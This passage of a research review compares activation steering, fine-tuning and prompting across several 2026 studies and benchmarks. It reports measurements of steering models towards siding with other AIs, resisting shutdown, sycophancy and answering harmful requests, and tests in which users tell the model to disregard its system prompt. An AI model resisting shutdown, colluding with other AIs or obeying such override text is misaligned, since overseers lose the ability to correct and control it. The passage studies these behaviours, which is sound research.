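where D(m) falls towards zero as the edit pushes activations off the surface. The fit was very good, usually explaining over 95% of the variation. But the preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, and Xu and colleagues inferred D from the curves instead of measuring the distance to the surface. The good fit is therefore weak evidence for the explanation.

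*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* reports that in tasks where the representations form circles and other curved shapes, steering in a straight line moved them off those shapes and produced unnatural outputs.

The same experiments also suggest that a more flexible edit does not necessarily perform better. Xu and colleagues trained all three kinds of edit at a single layer, using a loss that rewards preference and penalises lost utility. On ten AxBench concepts with Gemma, the steering vector scored 1.65 out of 2, LoRA 1.64 and the full weight change 1.62. DiffMean, which has the same form as the trained vector, scored 1.06. For bringing a concept into an answer, how the vector was found mattered much more than the form of the edit.

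### Steering vectors that training leaves behind

If small weight changes act like activation shifts, ordinary fine-tuning should sometimes install something close to a steering vector. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports one such case, subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model's outputs that have no apparent connection to that trait.

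The teacher was Qwen2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B with a system prompt such as "You love cats." It wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers filtered out any visible reference to cats. They then used LoRA to fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these outputs. When asked about its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than before.

Blank and colleagues computed a teacher vector, the average shift in activations caused by the system prompt, and a student vector, the average shift caused by fine-tuning. The two vectors became steadily more aligned during training. For students trained on ordinary number sequences, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1.

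Interventions showed that the vectors affected behaviour. Removing the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers stopped nearly all of the transfer. Resetting the student's activations along the student vector to their original level removed over half of the learned preference. Across 16 animals, students tended to learn the preferences that a steering vector could produce directly (a correlation of 0.75). Preferences for four animals that steering could not promote at all did not transfer.

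The student vector did not account for the whole effect. When students were trained with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, they learned the teacher's vector more weakly and less consistently, and the preference did not transfer. LoRA's restriction to low-rank changes may push training towards vector-like solutions, so the finding doesn't show that fine-tuning in general works this way.

### Old skills and new ones

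Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, asked how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning can be reproduced with constant vectors. They studied image and video generators that other groups had improved this way, for example to draw requested words correctly. They froze each original model, added vectors after every block and trained them to make its predictions match the improved model's. The vectors could differ between layers and stages of generation but were the same for every prompt.

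The vectors recovered 90.0–96.3% of the improvement in reward on six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% on two video models. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one of the image models, the vectors had 0.29 million parameters, compared with 18.8 million for the LoRA from reinforcement learning. Averaging the activation differences between the improved and original models, as CAA would, recovered much less than training the vectors. For drawing words, averaging recovered 21.5% of the improvement and training recovered 94.4%.

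It may seem odd that a constant vector can help a model draw different words for different prompts. The edit is constant only where it enters the model. Suppose it shifts the keys of all text tokens by δ, and an image token with query q puts a share m of its attention on the text. The new share m′ satisfies

m′/(1 − m′) = [m/(1 − m)] × exp(q · δ/√d),

where d is the length of the query. Since q depends on the prompt, so does the effect. When Meral and colleagues blocked the image tokens from reading the altered text information, only 20.5% of the improvement in drawing words remained. The limits on constant edits described above therefore apply to the edited layer, and not necessarily to the final output.

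Supervised fine-tuning on new subjects gave a different result. The researchers used LoRA to teach the image model the faces of six fictional people, then fitted constant vectors to the fine-tuned models. The vectors recovered only 68–83% of the gain in likeness for these faces, and 73–95% for four other new subjects. A LoRA with the same number of parameters outperformed the vectors on these subjects, although it had shown no advantage in most of the reinforcement learning tests.

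Meral and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly steers a model towards things it can already do. If so, constant vectors would work well because the frozen model already has the skill. They also cite work on language models in which steering vectors trained with a mathematics reward matched or nearly matched full reinforcement learning. A new face is information the model never had, so the edit has to supply it. Constant vectors still recovered most of the gain in that case, which suggests that using old skills and learning new ones differ in degree.

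## Experiments that give steering and fine-tuning the same data

If a constant vector can reproduce much of what training does, the next question is whether steering or fine-tuning gets more out of the same examples. The CAA paper made an early comparison, which started a long argument about whether it was fair. Its results are now partly out of date because it used Llama 2 Chat, a model from 2023.

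### The CAA comparison

Panickssery and colleagues built a steering vector for Llama 2 7B Chat for each of seven behaviours, using between 290 and 1,000 multiple-choice questions per behaviour. They also fine-tuned two copies of the model on the same questions, one to choose the answer that shows the behaviour and one to choose the opposite answer. All the models then answered 50 open-ended questions per behaviour, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 0 to 10.

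The table gives the average ratings. CAA used a strength of 1 to increase the behaviour and −1 to reduce it. The paper calls the fifth behaviour "survival instinct", but a high score means the model accepts being switched off.

| Behaviour | Unedited | Increase: CAA | Increase: SFT | Increase: both | Reduce: CAA | Reduce: SFT | Reduce: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
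| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 | 2.30 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 | 2.60 | 3.96 | 3.02 |
| Preferring short-term reward | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Accepting shutdown | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 | 4.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 | 4.60 | 4.34 | 4.36 |

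Fine-tuning alone increased the behaviour more than CAA alone in five of the seven cases, and reduced it more in four. Fine-tuning against hallucination raised the hallucination score from 3.28 to 3.96. CAA might have done better with larger multipliers, but these also made the text worse.

The most striking exception is sycophancy, where the model trained to be sycophantic scored 0.00 and CAA scored 1.26. The trained model chose the sycophantic answer on only 44% of held-out multiple-choice questions, and its average probability for that answer had fallen from 0.69 to 0.48. Panickssery and colleagues describe the low score as a failure to generalise from multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones, but the training had already failed on multiple-choice questions, so the result is weak evidence about generalisation.

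CAA did not always carry over to open-ended questions either. The refusal vector raised the probability of refusing on the multiple-choice test from 0.74 to 0.89 or lowered it to 0.42, but it had almost no effect on open-ended questions.

Adding CAA to a fine-tuned model moved the score further in both directions than fine-tuning alone for three behaviours: corrigibility, hallucination and short-term reward. But the combination beat both single methods in both directions only for corrigibility. For example, CAA alone reduced hallucination the most.

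Combining fine-tuning with steering could also produce odd results. A model trained against short-term reward scored 0.92, but adding the vector for that behaviour raised its score to 6.00, more than undoing the training. A model trained to resist shutdown stayed at 0.00 whether the vector was added or subtracted.

Panickssery and colleagues did not optimize the settings for fine-tuning, which exceeded 90% accuracy on held-out multiple-choice questions in only 6 of 14 runs. They acknowledge that better settings could reduce the benefit of adding CAA to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning already did better in most of the comparisons, so better settings would probably have increased its lead.

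### System prompts and general knowledge

Panickssery and colleagues also compared CAA with one-sentence system prompts, using the 13-billion-weight model and multiple-choice questions. Averaged over the seven behaviours, the unedited model gave the answer matching the behaviour a probability of 0.51. A prompt asking for the behaviour raised this to 0.66, the CAA vector to 0.68, and the two together to 0.80. When the aim was to reduce the behaviour, the prompt lowered the probability to 0.46, the vector to 0.42, and the two together to 0.37.

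On these figures, CAA clearly adds to the effect of a prompt. But it was tested on questions in the same format as those used to produce the vectors, which gave it an advantage. The prompts were also simple, and the one for sycophancy only told the model to be agreeable and make others feel good. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of a sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

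Panickssery and colleagues tested general knowledge with questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, cut down to two options each. The unedited 13B model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63, and steering left it between 0.57 and 0.65. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered it to 0.57 and subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered it to 0.58, and these are two of the edits a developer would be most likely to want. Guessing would score 0.50, so the drop to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's margin over chance, though Panickssery and colleagues consider the effect minor.

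On TruthfulQA, subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the 13B model's score from 0.60 to 0.62, and adding it lowered the score to 0.57. Both changes were small and in the expected direction.

### The dispute over the baseline

The argument began in 2023, before the paper appeared. Alex Turner, one of its authors, thought early results showed that steering had produced less sycophancy than Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 2. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Meta had probably not tried to remove sycophancy, and that ordinary training would remove it if someone tried. Turner answered that he expected the benefits of the two methods to add up, and that he had not meant fine-tuning couldn't do as well.

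In an early version of the CAA experiment, the researchers fine-tuned only one layer, and the model reached over 95% accuracy on held-out multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, the share of answers that Claude 2 judged sycophantic rose from 8% to 12.5% with fine-tuning, to 22% with the vector and to 32.5% with both. This is better evidence that vectors generalise well than the published sycophancy result, because here fine-tuning had succeeded on the multiple-choice format it was trained on.

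Greenblatt's claim was about reducing sycophancy, though. Fine-tuning reduced it to 2%, the vector to 1%, and the combination to 2%. With so little sycophancy left, the test couldn't show whether the benefits of the two methods were additive. Turner agreed that testing this would require a harder set of questions. The published comparison has the same problem, since the unedited model scored only 0.58 out of 10.

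Turner also gave a reason why steering might extract something that fine-tuning leaves behind. Let p be the model's probability for the answer letter it is being trained to choose, and let z be the log-odds of that letter. The training loss is −log p, and its gradient is

d(−log p)/dz = −(1 − p).

As p approaches 1, the gradient vanishes, so further training on the question has almost no effect. CAA supplies both letters and averages h⁺ − h⁻. This difference does not contain p, so it can remain large even if the model would almost never choose one of the letters. Turner compared the model to a hungry person who has already learned always to turn towards the doughnut shop. More practice at that junction changes nothing, but one could still use the difference between the person's appetite near the shop and far from it to make them want doughnuts elsewhere.

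The argument explains how a vector could have a further effect on a fully trained model, but it does not show that every kind of training would miss the same information. Greenblatt suggested applying DPO to the same contrast pairs. Another participant suggested giving more weight to answers the model initially finds unlikely, so an answer with probability 0.2 would count four times as much as one with probability 0.8. Panickssery and colleagues tried neither, although they mention a contrastive loss as a possible improvement.

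Greenblatt also objected that the test trained models on answer letters but judged them on free text, whereas a developer who cares about free text would normally train on it. Such generalisation tests are still useful where good examples are hard to write, but they don't show which method developers should choose when good examples are available.

Greenblatt at first overlooked the contrast pairs, then thought they might explain the sample efficiency. Turner pointed to experiments with a related method, in-context vectors, which did better than fine-tuning even with unmatched examples. Greenblatt then accepted that steering sometimes needs less data than LoRA, unless the experiments had mistakes such as a badly chosen learning rate, and that pairing was not always the main reason. Turner stopped presenting Greenblatt as the main opponent of his prediction, but still expected the benefits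 to add up.

Greenblatt still doubted that steering would improve a model after well-tuned training on plenty of good demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning. He thought learning from very few examples could matter for safety in one case, when a developer catches a model doing something terrible and has to correct it before using it again.

### Ten examples per task

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, tested steering and fine-tuning on 11 tasks, each with only ten prompts and example responses. They used Qwen2.5 7B and three Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights. The prompts did not state the desired behaviour. The programming prompts, for instance, gave a problem without naming a language, and the example responses were in C++.

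Their method, contextual linear activation steering (CLAS), keeps a fixed direction but lets the strength depend on the activation:

h′ = h + (c · h + b)d.

Here d is a steering vector of length 1, and training on the ten responses adjusts c and b at each layer. In the two-dimensional example, d = (1, 0), c = (−1, 0) and b = 0 would move A from (3, 2) to (0, 2) and leave B at (0, 2).

CLAS has the same form as DiReFT at rank 1, except that DiReFT also learns the direction d. Hsu and colleagues used DiReFT as their ReFT baseline and also included rank-1 LoRA as a baseline. Comparing CLAS with ReFT therefore tests whether it helps to fix the direction in advance.

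To find d, the steering methods also used between 50 and 200 prompts labelled by whether they contained the concept. The fine-tuning methods did not get these labels, so the data was not quite equal, though the labels are much easier to produce than full responses. The main experiments used a nonlinear classifier called a recursive feature machine and took d to be the direction to which its output was most sensitive.

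The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models, with 50 test prompts per task. Fixed steering used the same directions as CLAS, with one strength for all layers.

| Task | Fixed steering | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 87.8 | 90.8 | 83.8 | 83.0 |
| Overly complex vocabulary | 81.8 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 51.8 |
| Step-by-step mathematics | 42.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 |
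| Positive sentiment | 86.0 | 87.5 | 87.3 | 92.3 |
| Answering harmful requests | 62.0 | 80.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Programming in C++ | 57.0 | 62.5 | 62.8 | 61.0 |
| Truthful answers | 58.5 | 79.5 | 82.5 | 70.5 |
| Translation | 43.3 | 65.0 | 87.3 | 88.3 |
| Avoiding repetition | 58.5 | 93.8 | 96.8 | 98.3 |
| Personal-style summaries | 55.8 | 64.8 | 45.8 | 30.3 |
| Refusing toxic requests | 95.0 | 94.5 | 95.5 | 97.0 |

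CLAS had the best average, but LoRA or ReFT beat it on seven of the 11 tasks. Its lead comes mostly from the tasks on vocabulary, summaries and answering harmful requests. The models fine-tuned to answer harmful requests also got worse in general, with their average accuracy across all the tasks falling by 31 to 67 points. Hsu and colleagues used only one learning rate for rank-1 fine-tuning, so a lower learning rate might have avoided this drop.

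Fixed steering did about as well as CLAS on vocabulary, sentiment and refusal, but much worse on mathematics, translation and repetition. Both methods used the same directions, so the difference must come from the strengths. CLAS also sets a separate strength for each layer, but this alone doesn't explain its advantage. When Hsu and colleagues trained a separate constant strength for each layer, average accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 79.3% for CLAS.

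CLAS was also faster to tune. On Qwen, training it took 168 seconds per task, while searching for a fixed strength took about an hour. CLAS could also make one part of a response more positive and another more negative, which a single fixed strength can't do.

Despite its extra flexibility, CLAS sometimes had larger side effects than fixed steering. When used to steer the 70-billion-weight Llama towards refusing toxic requests, CLAS lowered the model's average accuracy across the tasks by 30 points, compared with 8 for fixed steering. Simply asking Qwen for the behaviour worked better than CLAS on six of the 11 tasks.

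### Turning the vector into a weight edit

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, compared steering with both fine-tuning and a method that uses a steering vector to edit the weights. They take a component that writes to the residual stream, such as an attention head or a single MLP neuron, and change its weight matrix W by

ΔW = λv̂k̂ᵀ.

The vector v̂ is the steering direction, so the edit changes the component's output only along that direction. The vector k̂ points along Wᵀv, which makes the edit strongest on inputs that already produce output along v. The number λ depends on how closely the component's average output aligns with v. It is positive for components that promote the behaviour, negative for those that oppose it, and zero for those with little connection to it. Computing the edit requires no gradient training.

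The experiments covered refusing harmful requests, answering truthfully and reasoning more briefly. For refusal, the examples were refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. For truthfulness, they were the model's own true and false answers, as judged by another model. For brevity, they were the shortest 5% and longest 5% of the model's own solutions to school mathematics problems.

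On Llama 2 7B Chat, Steer2Edit raised the refusal rate under two jailbreak attacks from 49.9% to 88.2%, but average accuracy on three unrelated tests fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. Sun and colleagues report that their method beat the best steering baseline by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening reasoning, at equal accuracy on unrelated tests.

Full fine-tuning on the same examples did worse. It increased refusals, but the models also refused harmless requests and lost accuracy, especially Mistral 7B. It made answers somewhat more truthful, but with a noticeable downside, and it shortened reasoning about as efficiently as steering. Rank-1 LoRA had little effect in any of the three settings.

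The comparison favours the vector-based methods because fine-tuning used only the positive examples. In the refusal experiment, the steering vector came from both refusals and helpful answers, while fine-tuning used only refusals. The fine-tuned models refused too much, as one would expect. A fairer baseline would have trained on both refusals and helpful answers.

Sun and colleagues attribute the weak LoRA results to rank 1 having too little capacity. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Hsu and colleagues' experiments, where rank-1 LoRA learned from ten examples to refuse toxic requests, with an average accuracy of 95.5%. The training settings seem a more likely cause. Steer2Edit, by contrast, was tuned with a search over 125 combinations of settings, followed by a finer search.

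### Where the sample efficiency comes from

Pairing can make an averaged vector much more precise. Suppose that activations vary between questions with variance σ² along some direction, and that the two copies of a question have correlation ρ. The average difference over N pairs then has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ)/N.

For unmatched examples, ρ is 0. If ρ is 0.9 for matched pairs, 100 pairs give as precise an average as 1,000 unmatched ones. Matching matters less as the dataset grows, because the matched and unmatched averages converge on the same vector if the questions on each side are of the same kind.

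Steering can work without paired data, however. Sun and colleagues built their refusal vector from harmful and harmless requests that did not match. Training on comparisons between two responses doesn't guarantee a large gain either, since RePS brought only a small improvement. Models trained on refusals alone refused too often, which suggests that having negative examples may matter more than matching them.

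The number of trained parameters only partly explains the differences in performance. Fixed steering used the ten responses to set a single parameter, while CLAS learned about 131,000 for the eight-billion-parameter Llama and did much better. Raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 4 or 8 had no consistent effect. ReFT's average over ten tasks fell from 75% to 69% at higher ranks, but the learning rate also changed.

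The advantage of CLAS depended heavily on the amount of data. These are the averages over all tasks and models:

| Example responses | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.3 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| 100 | 82.7 | 85.0 | 82.3 |
| 450 | 83.9 | 81.2 | 82.4 |

With 100 responses, LoRA had overtaken CLAS. Its later decline is odd and may be due to the training settings. Fixed steering averaged 66.2% with ten responses, slightly below LoRA, even though it also had the labelled prompts. Plain additive steering was therefore no more sample-efficient than fine-tuning in this test.

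Hsu and colleagues also ran CLAS with random directions, which need no labelled prompts. Its average fell to 61.9%, below both LoRA and ReFT, so much of its advantage with ten responses came from the additional labels.

Those labels helped more on some tasks than on others. For translation, a random direction improved accuracy by 56 points and the steering vector by 47, so the ten responses were enough to teach the model what to do. For complex vocabulary, the random direction improved accuracy by only 7 points and the steering vector by 70. For summaries, the gains were 6 and 33 points. LoRA and ReFT also did poorly on these last two tasks with ten examples. Labelled prompts seem to help most when the target is a style that a few responses don't make clear.

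## Large benchmarks that rank the methods

With only 11 tasks, two or three unusual ones can decide which method comes out ahead. Two benchmarks use hundreds of concepts instead. One is AxBench, from January 2025. The other is SteerScope, from October 2026, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*

### How AxBench scores an answer

For AxBench, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from a public list of features that researchers had found in Google's Gemma 2 models. A typical one is "terms related to apple trees". Each concept came with 144 training examples, half containing the concept. Wu and colleagues steered the Gemma 2 chat models with two and nine billion weights (2B and 9B), at two depths each.

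The steered model then answers ordinary instructions that have nothing to do with the concept. There are ten per concept. Five serve to choose the steering strength and the other five provide the score. Answers stop after 128 tokens, or about 100 words. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether the concept appears (c), whether the answer addresses the instruction (i), and whether it is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

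score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or zero if any of the three is zero.

Suppose the instruction is "How do I boil an egg?" and the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. Four invented answers show how the harmonic mean differs from an ordinary one:

| Answer | c | i | f | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the timing and compares the yolk's colour to the bridge's | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
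| Gives the timing and vaguely mentions a bridge | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Tells the history of the bridge and ignores the egg | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.00 |
| Gives a normal recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.00 |

The last answer is what an unsteered model would write, so a method that has no effect gets no credit. A method also gets no credit if it steers so strongly that the model no longer answers the question.

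Every answer that doesn't score zero scores at least 1, so the share of nonzero answers can't exceed a method's average score. If the average is 0.24, at least 76% of the answers scored zero.

### The AxBench ranking

These are the averages over both models and both depths:

| Method | Where it acts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input text | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Prompt tokens, four layers | 0.741 |
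| LoRA | Weights, four layers | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | All tokens, one layer | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | All tokens, one layer | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | All tokens, one layer | 0.165 |

Prompting's lead comes entirely from the larger model. On the 2B model, prompting and LoReFT both scored about 0.71. On the 9B model, prompting rose to 1.07 and LoReFT only to 0.77. A bigger model follows written instructions better, which seems to have helped prompting much more than the edits.

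The gap between LoReFT and DiffMean reflects several differences, because LoReFT acts at four layers and its edit depends on the activation. Comparing ReFT-r1 with DiffMean is cleaner because both add a single vector at one layer. ReFT-r1's trained vector scored more than twice as high as DiffMean's averaged one.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't, and DiffMean was among the best. Its low score is therefore not due to a failure to find the concept; here too, a method that was good at detection was not good at control.

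### A reply on behalf of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a shallow network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It learns without labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature represents. To steer a model, researchers set the chosen feature to a high value and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Many researchers had hoped sparse autoencoders would provide thousands of ready-made steering vectors, and the AxBench result disappointed them.

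Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that much of the fault lay with the features' public labels, which come from language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. For each feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and checked how well a high share predicted each tag. A feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got the label "baseball". They discarded rare tags and features with little expected effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature.

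With these labels, features from several forums steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as AxBench's reference score for LoRA. Prompting was still better.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because the LoRA score came from AxBench's own concepts, which were fixed in advance, while the autoencoder's came from its 50 best matches. The tags were also easier targets, since prompting scored higher on them too, and LoRA might have done the same. The concept score alone still supports a narrower conclusion, since prompting had a large advantage over the autoencoder with the public labels but almost none with the new ones. The autoencoder's features can therefore control text, provided that it has learned the desired concept and someone has labeled it correctly.

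SteerScope also compares two autoencoder methods. One steers with the feature that best detects the concept in labelled examples, and the other steers with the feature listed for that concept. The first method did slightly worse on both models, though neither method steered well.

Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model. They think their method is mainly useful for checking what a feature means, and they don't recommend it for products.

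### Larger models, and users who push back

Wu and colleagues later ran AxBench on two models from 2025, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, in their study of the RePS preference loss. They used 100 concepts and allowed answers of up to 768 tokens, so the scores are not comparable with those for Gemma 2. All three edits in the table used RePS.

| Method | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.486 | 1.547 |
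| Single trained vector | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT | 0.651 | 0.436 |

Prompting still ranks first, but the order of the methods below it has reversed. LoReFT was the best edit in the original ranking and is the worst here, probably in part because of its tuning problems. Whatever the cause, a ranking on a 2B model is a poor predictor of the ranking on a 27B model.

Wu and colleagues also tried to keep a concept out of the answer. Prompting won again, by 1.26 to 1.03 on the 27B model. In a separate test with 20 simple rules about the form of an answer, the user told the model to disregard its system prompt. On the 27B model, the system prompt scored 0.28, while the vector, which a user can't override by writing text, scored 0.73. The system prompt had scored 0.77 on the 2B model, so its protection weakened as the models grew, presumably because a model that is better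 at following instructions also follows the attacker's.

The vector's advantage was smaller against another attack, which fills the context with examples of the rule being broken. On Gemma 3 12B, the vector did far better than a system prompt in its usual place, before the user's message, but only about as well as one placed after the message. With the later placement, however, the model sometimes reveals the system prompt's contents.

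### Broad aims and fine details

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) suggests that the level of detail matters as well. It tests personality, sentiment and language features at three levels, from a broad aim to fine detail. Activation steering matched prompting and sometimes beat it at the broadest level, but fell well behind at the two finer levels. Prompting scored about the same at all three levels. RePS was consistently better than DiffMean.

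Studies may disagree partly because some test broader concepts than others. Adding a single direction can plausibly make a model "more cheerful", but many of AxBench's concepts are much more specific, and a prompt can state the specifics.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) looked for the reason in how a prompt changes activations. It found that a prompt strongly changes the activations of some tokens and barely changes those of others, whereas most steering methods change every token's about equally. Its method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), learns to imitate the prompt's effect and sets the steering strength for each token based on that token's activation. PSR compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. The finding fits the results for CLAS, which also improved on fixed steering by letting the strength vary.

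### What SteerScope adds

The only side effects AxBench measures are any drop in instruction-following or fluency, so it would not detect that a steered model had become worse at arithmetic or easier to trick. Yang and colleagues built SteerScope to look for other side effects. They tested 23 methods, plus a control that uses a random split of the examples, on the same two Gemma 2 models.

SteerScope has 15 measures. One is the AxBench concept score, and eleven concern side effects:

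- **Language:** fluency.
- **Abilities:** general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, and two measures of following instructions.
- **Safety and reliability:** success of jailbreaks, refusal of harmless requests, two scores for social bias, and truthfulness.

The remaining three cover how well a method transfers to other languages, how many training examples it needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets.

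The training data is cleaner than AxBench's. For each concept, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 pairs of answers, and both answers in a pair respond to the same instruction. A difference of means should therefore pick up less of one model's writing style. This tests DiffMean under conditions closer to CAA's.

The better data barely helped DiffMean. With it, DiffMean improved the overall score for English prompts by 0.22 on the 2B model and 0.35 on the 9B model. Its AxBench scores at the same layer were 0.18 and 0.32. The two tests differ in other ways, but badly matched examples can't have been DiffMean's main problem.

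To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues express each loss as a fraction of the measure's range and take the average:

composite = (1/11) Σⱼ (loss on measure j) / (range of measure j).

If fluency falls from 2.0 to 1.6 and knowledge from 70% to 65%, the two fractions are 0.20 and 0.05. If the other nine measures don't change, the composite is 0.25/11, or about 0.02. A serious loss on one measure can therefore barely change the average. The eleven measures also ranked the methods differently. Their rankings agreed more on the 9B model than on the 2B model, and the ranking by refusal of harmless requests often conflicted with the others.

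### More of the concept, more side effects

Most activation methods have an adjustable strength, so each one traces a curve, with the concept score on one axis and the composite on the other. Prompting has no such setting, so it is a single point. A method would clearly beat prompting if some point on its curve had a higher concept score and a lower composite than prompting. None of the activation methods had such a point on either model.

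Several methods did produce more of the concept than prompting, but they did worse on other measures. The version of PSR that edits every layer raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, but its composite scores were 0.11 and 0.12. Prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and 1.08 on the English prompts of the language test described below. LoReFT's gains on that test were also larger than prompting's, at 1.21 and 1.23. But on the 9B model LoReFT lowered the score for addressing the instruction by 0.39 points out of 2, while prompting lowered it by only 0.04.

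Weighting eleven measures equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. Some other method beat prompting on both counts in under 0.2% of these sets. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, the share rose to about 11% on the 2B model and 8% on the 9B model. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find an edit that beats the prompt, but would have to look for it measure by measure.

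Trained edits generally offered better trade-offs than averaged directions. RePS and DiffMean make the most informative comparison because both add one constant vector at the same layer and learn from positive and negative answers. At their chosen strengths on the 9B model, RePS raised the concept score by 1.39 points and DiffMean by 0.46, while each lost about 0.14 points of fluency. RePS reduced the instruction-following score more, by 0.66 points against 0.38 for DiffMean. Yang and colleagues suggest that training helps because it uses feedback from the task, whereas averaging activations does not directly limit how behaviour changes.

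Weak steering along some concept vectors raised the 2B model's general-knowledge score, although the steering was not aimed at it. Reversing the vectors removed the gain or lowered the score below that of the unsteered model. Because the sign mattered, the gain more likely came from overlap between the vectors and directions the model uses for other things than from a general effect of slight disturbances.

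### Other languages

Yang and colleagues built the edits from their usual training examples and gave the models the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For each method, they used a single strength across all five languages. They had chosen it based on results on English prompts, which may slightly inflate the English scores.

The table shows the gain in overall score over the unsteered model in the same language. "Other" is the average gain in the four languages other than English, and "kept" is that average as a share of the English gain.

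| Method | 2B: English | 2B: other | 2B: kept | 9B: English | 9B: other | 9B: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.84 | 0.85 | 100% | 1.03 | 0.98 | 95% |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.74 | 92% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 94% |
| LoReFT | 0.88 | 0.69 | 79% | 0.92 | 0.73 | 80% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 66% | 0.58 | 0.35 | 61% |
| DiffMean | 0.22 | 0.10 | 46% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 88% |

Prompting and LoRA carried over almost completely, and LoReFT lost about a fifth of its effect. The share of DiffMean's effect that carried over differs so much between the models that one can infer little about the method from it, and DiffMean's gains were small to begin with.

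Edits that worked less well outside English usually still produced the concept, so a developer who checked only for the concept would have missed most of the decline. On the 2B model, DiffMean raised the concept score by 0.31 points both in English and in other languages. But outside English, the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58 points, and the loss on addressing the instruction grew from 0.27 to 0.61. Of the 13 methods with a large enough effect on this model, 11 followed the instruction less closely outside English than in English.

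ReFT-r1 on the 9B model is an extreme case. It kept its full effect on the concept score, but outside English it lowered the instruction score by 1.27 points out of 2, so many of its answers must have had little to do with the question.

### Where classifier guidance stands

SteerScope covers two methods related to classifier guidance, ODESteer and a single-step version of it. Yang and colleagues left both out of their main language table because neither improved the overall English score by at least 0.1. With a smaller gain, the share of the gain kept in other languages would be mostly noise.

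In the full appendix results, ODESteer's English gain was 0.031 on the 2B model and 0.037 on the 9B model, compared with −0.006 and 0.027 for the random control. On the 9B model, ODESteer was barely distinguishable from a vector with no connection to the concept. The single-step version did slightly better, at 0.034 and 0.053, so recomputing the direction between steps brought no benefit here.

This is far from the improvements that the ODESteer paper reported for truthfulness, helpfulness and toxicity. The difference in tasks may be one reason. Making a false answer true means choosing between things the model might say anyway, and a boundary between good and bad activations could be enough for that. But mentioning apple trees in an answer about tax requires text the model would almost never write. Neither ODESteer's training nor DiffMean's averaging is based on the text that the steered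 model produces.

Poorly chosen settings might also explain the result, although Yang and colleagues tried 14 strengths per model. The result is evidence against ODESteer as a way of inserting concepts. It doesn't show how well guidance by predicted reward would do on the same measures, because the comparison didn't include RE-Control or any other method that follows a value function.

### How much data the methods need

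Yang and colleagues also retrained the methods on 6, 12, 36 and 72 examples per concept and compared each gain with the gain from all 144. On the 9B model, DiffMean kept a relatively large share of its effect with a few examples, while LoRA, ReFT-r1 and the all-layer version of PSR needed more data to approach their full effect. HyperSteer also kept a large share, but it is a network trained on many concepts to produce a vector from a description, so it had learned from far more examples than the few for one concept.

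A share of a small total can be misleading. In a separate test, each method was trained five times, each time on a different sample of 24 examples per concept. The table shows the average gain in overall score and, for the 2B model, the typical standard deviation between samples.

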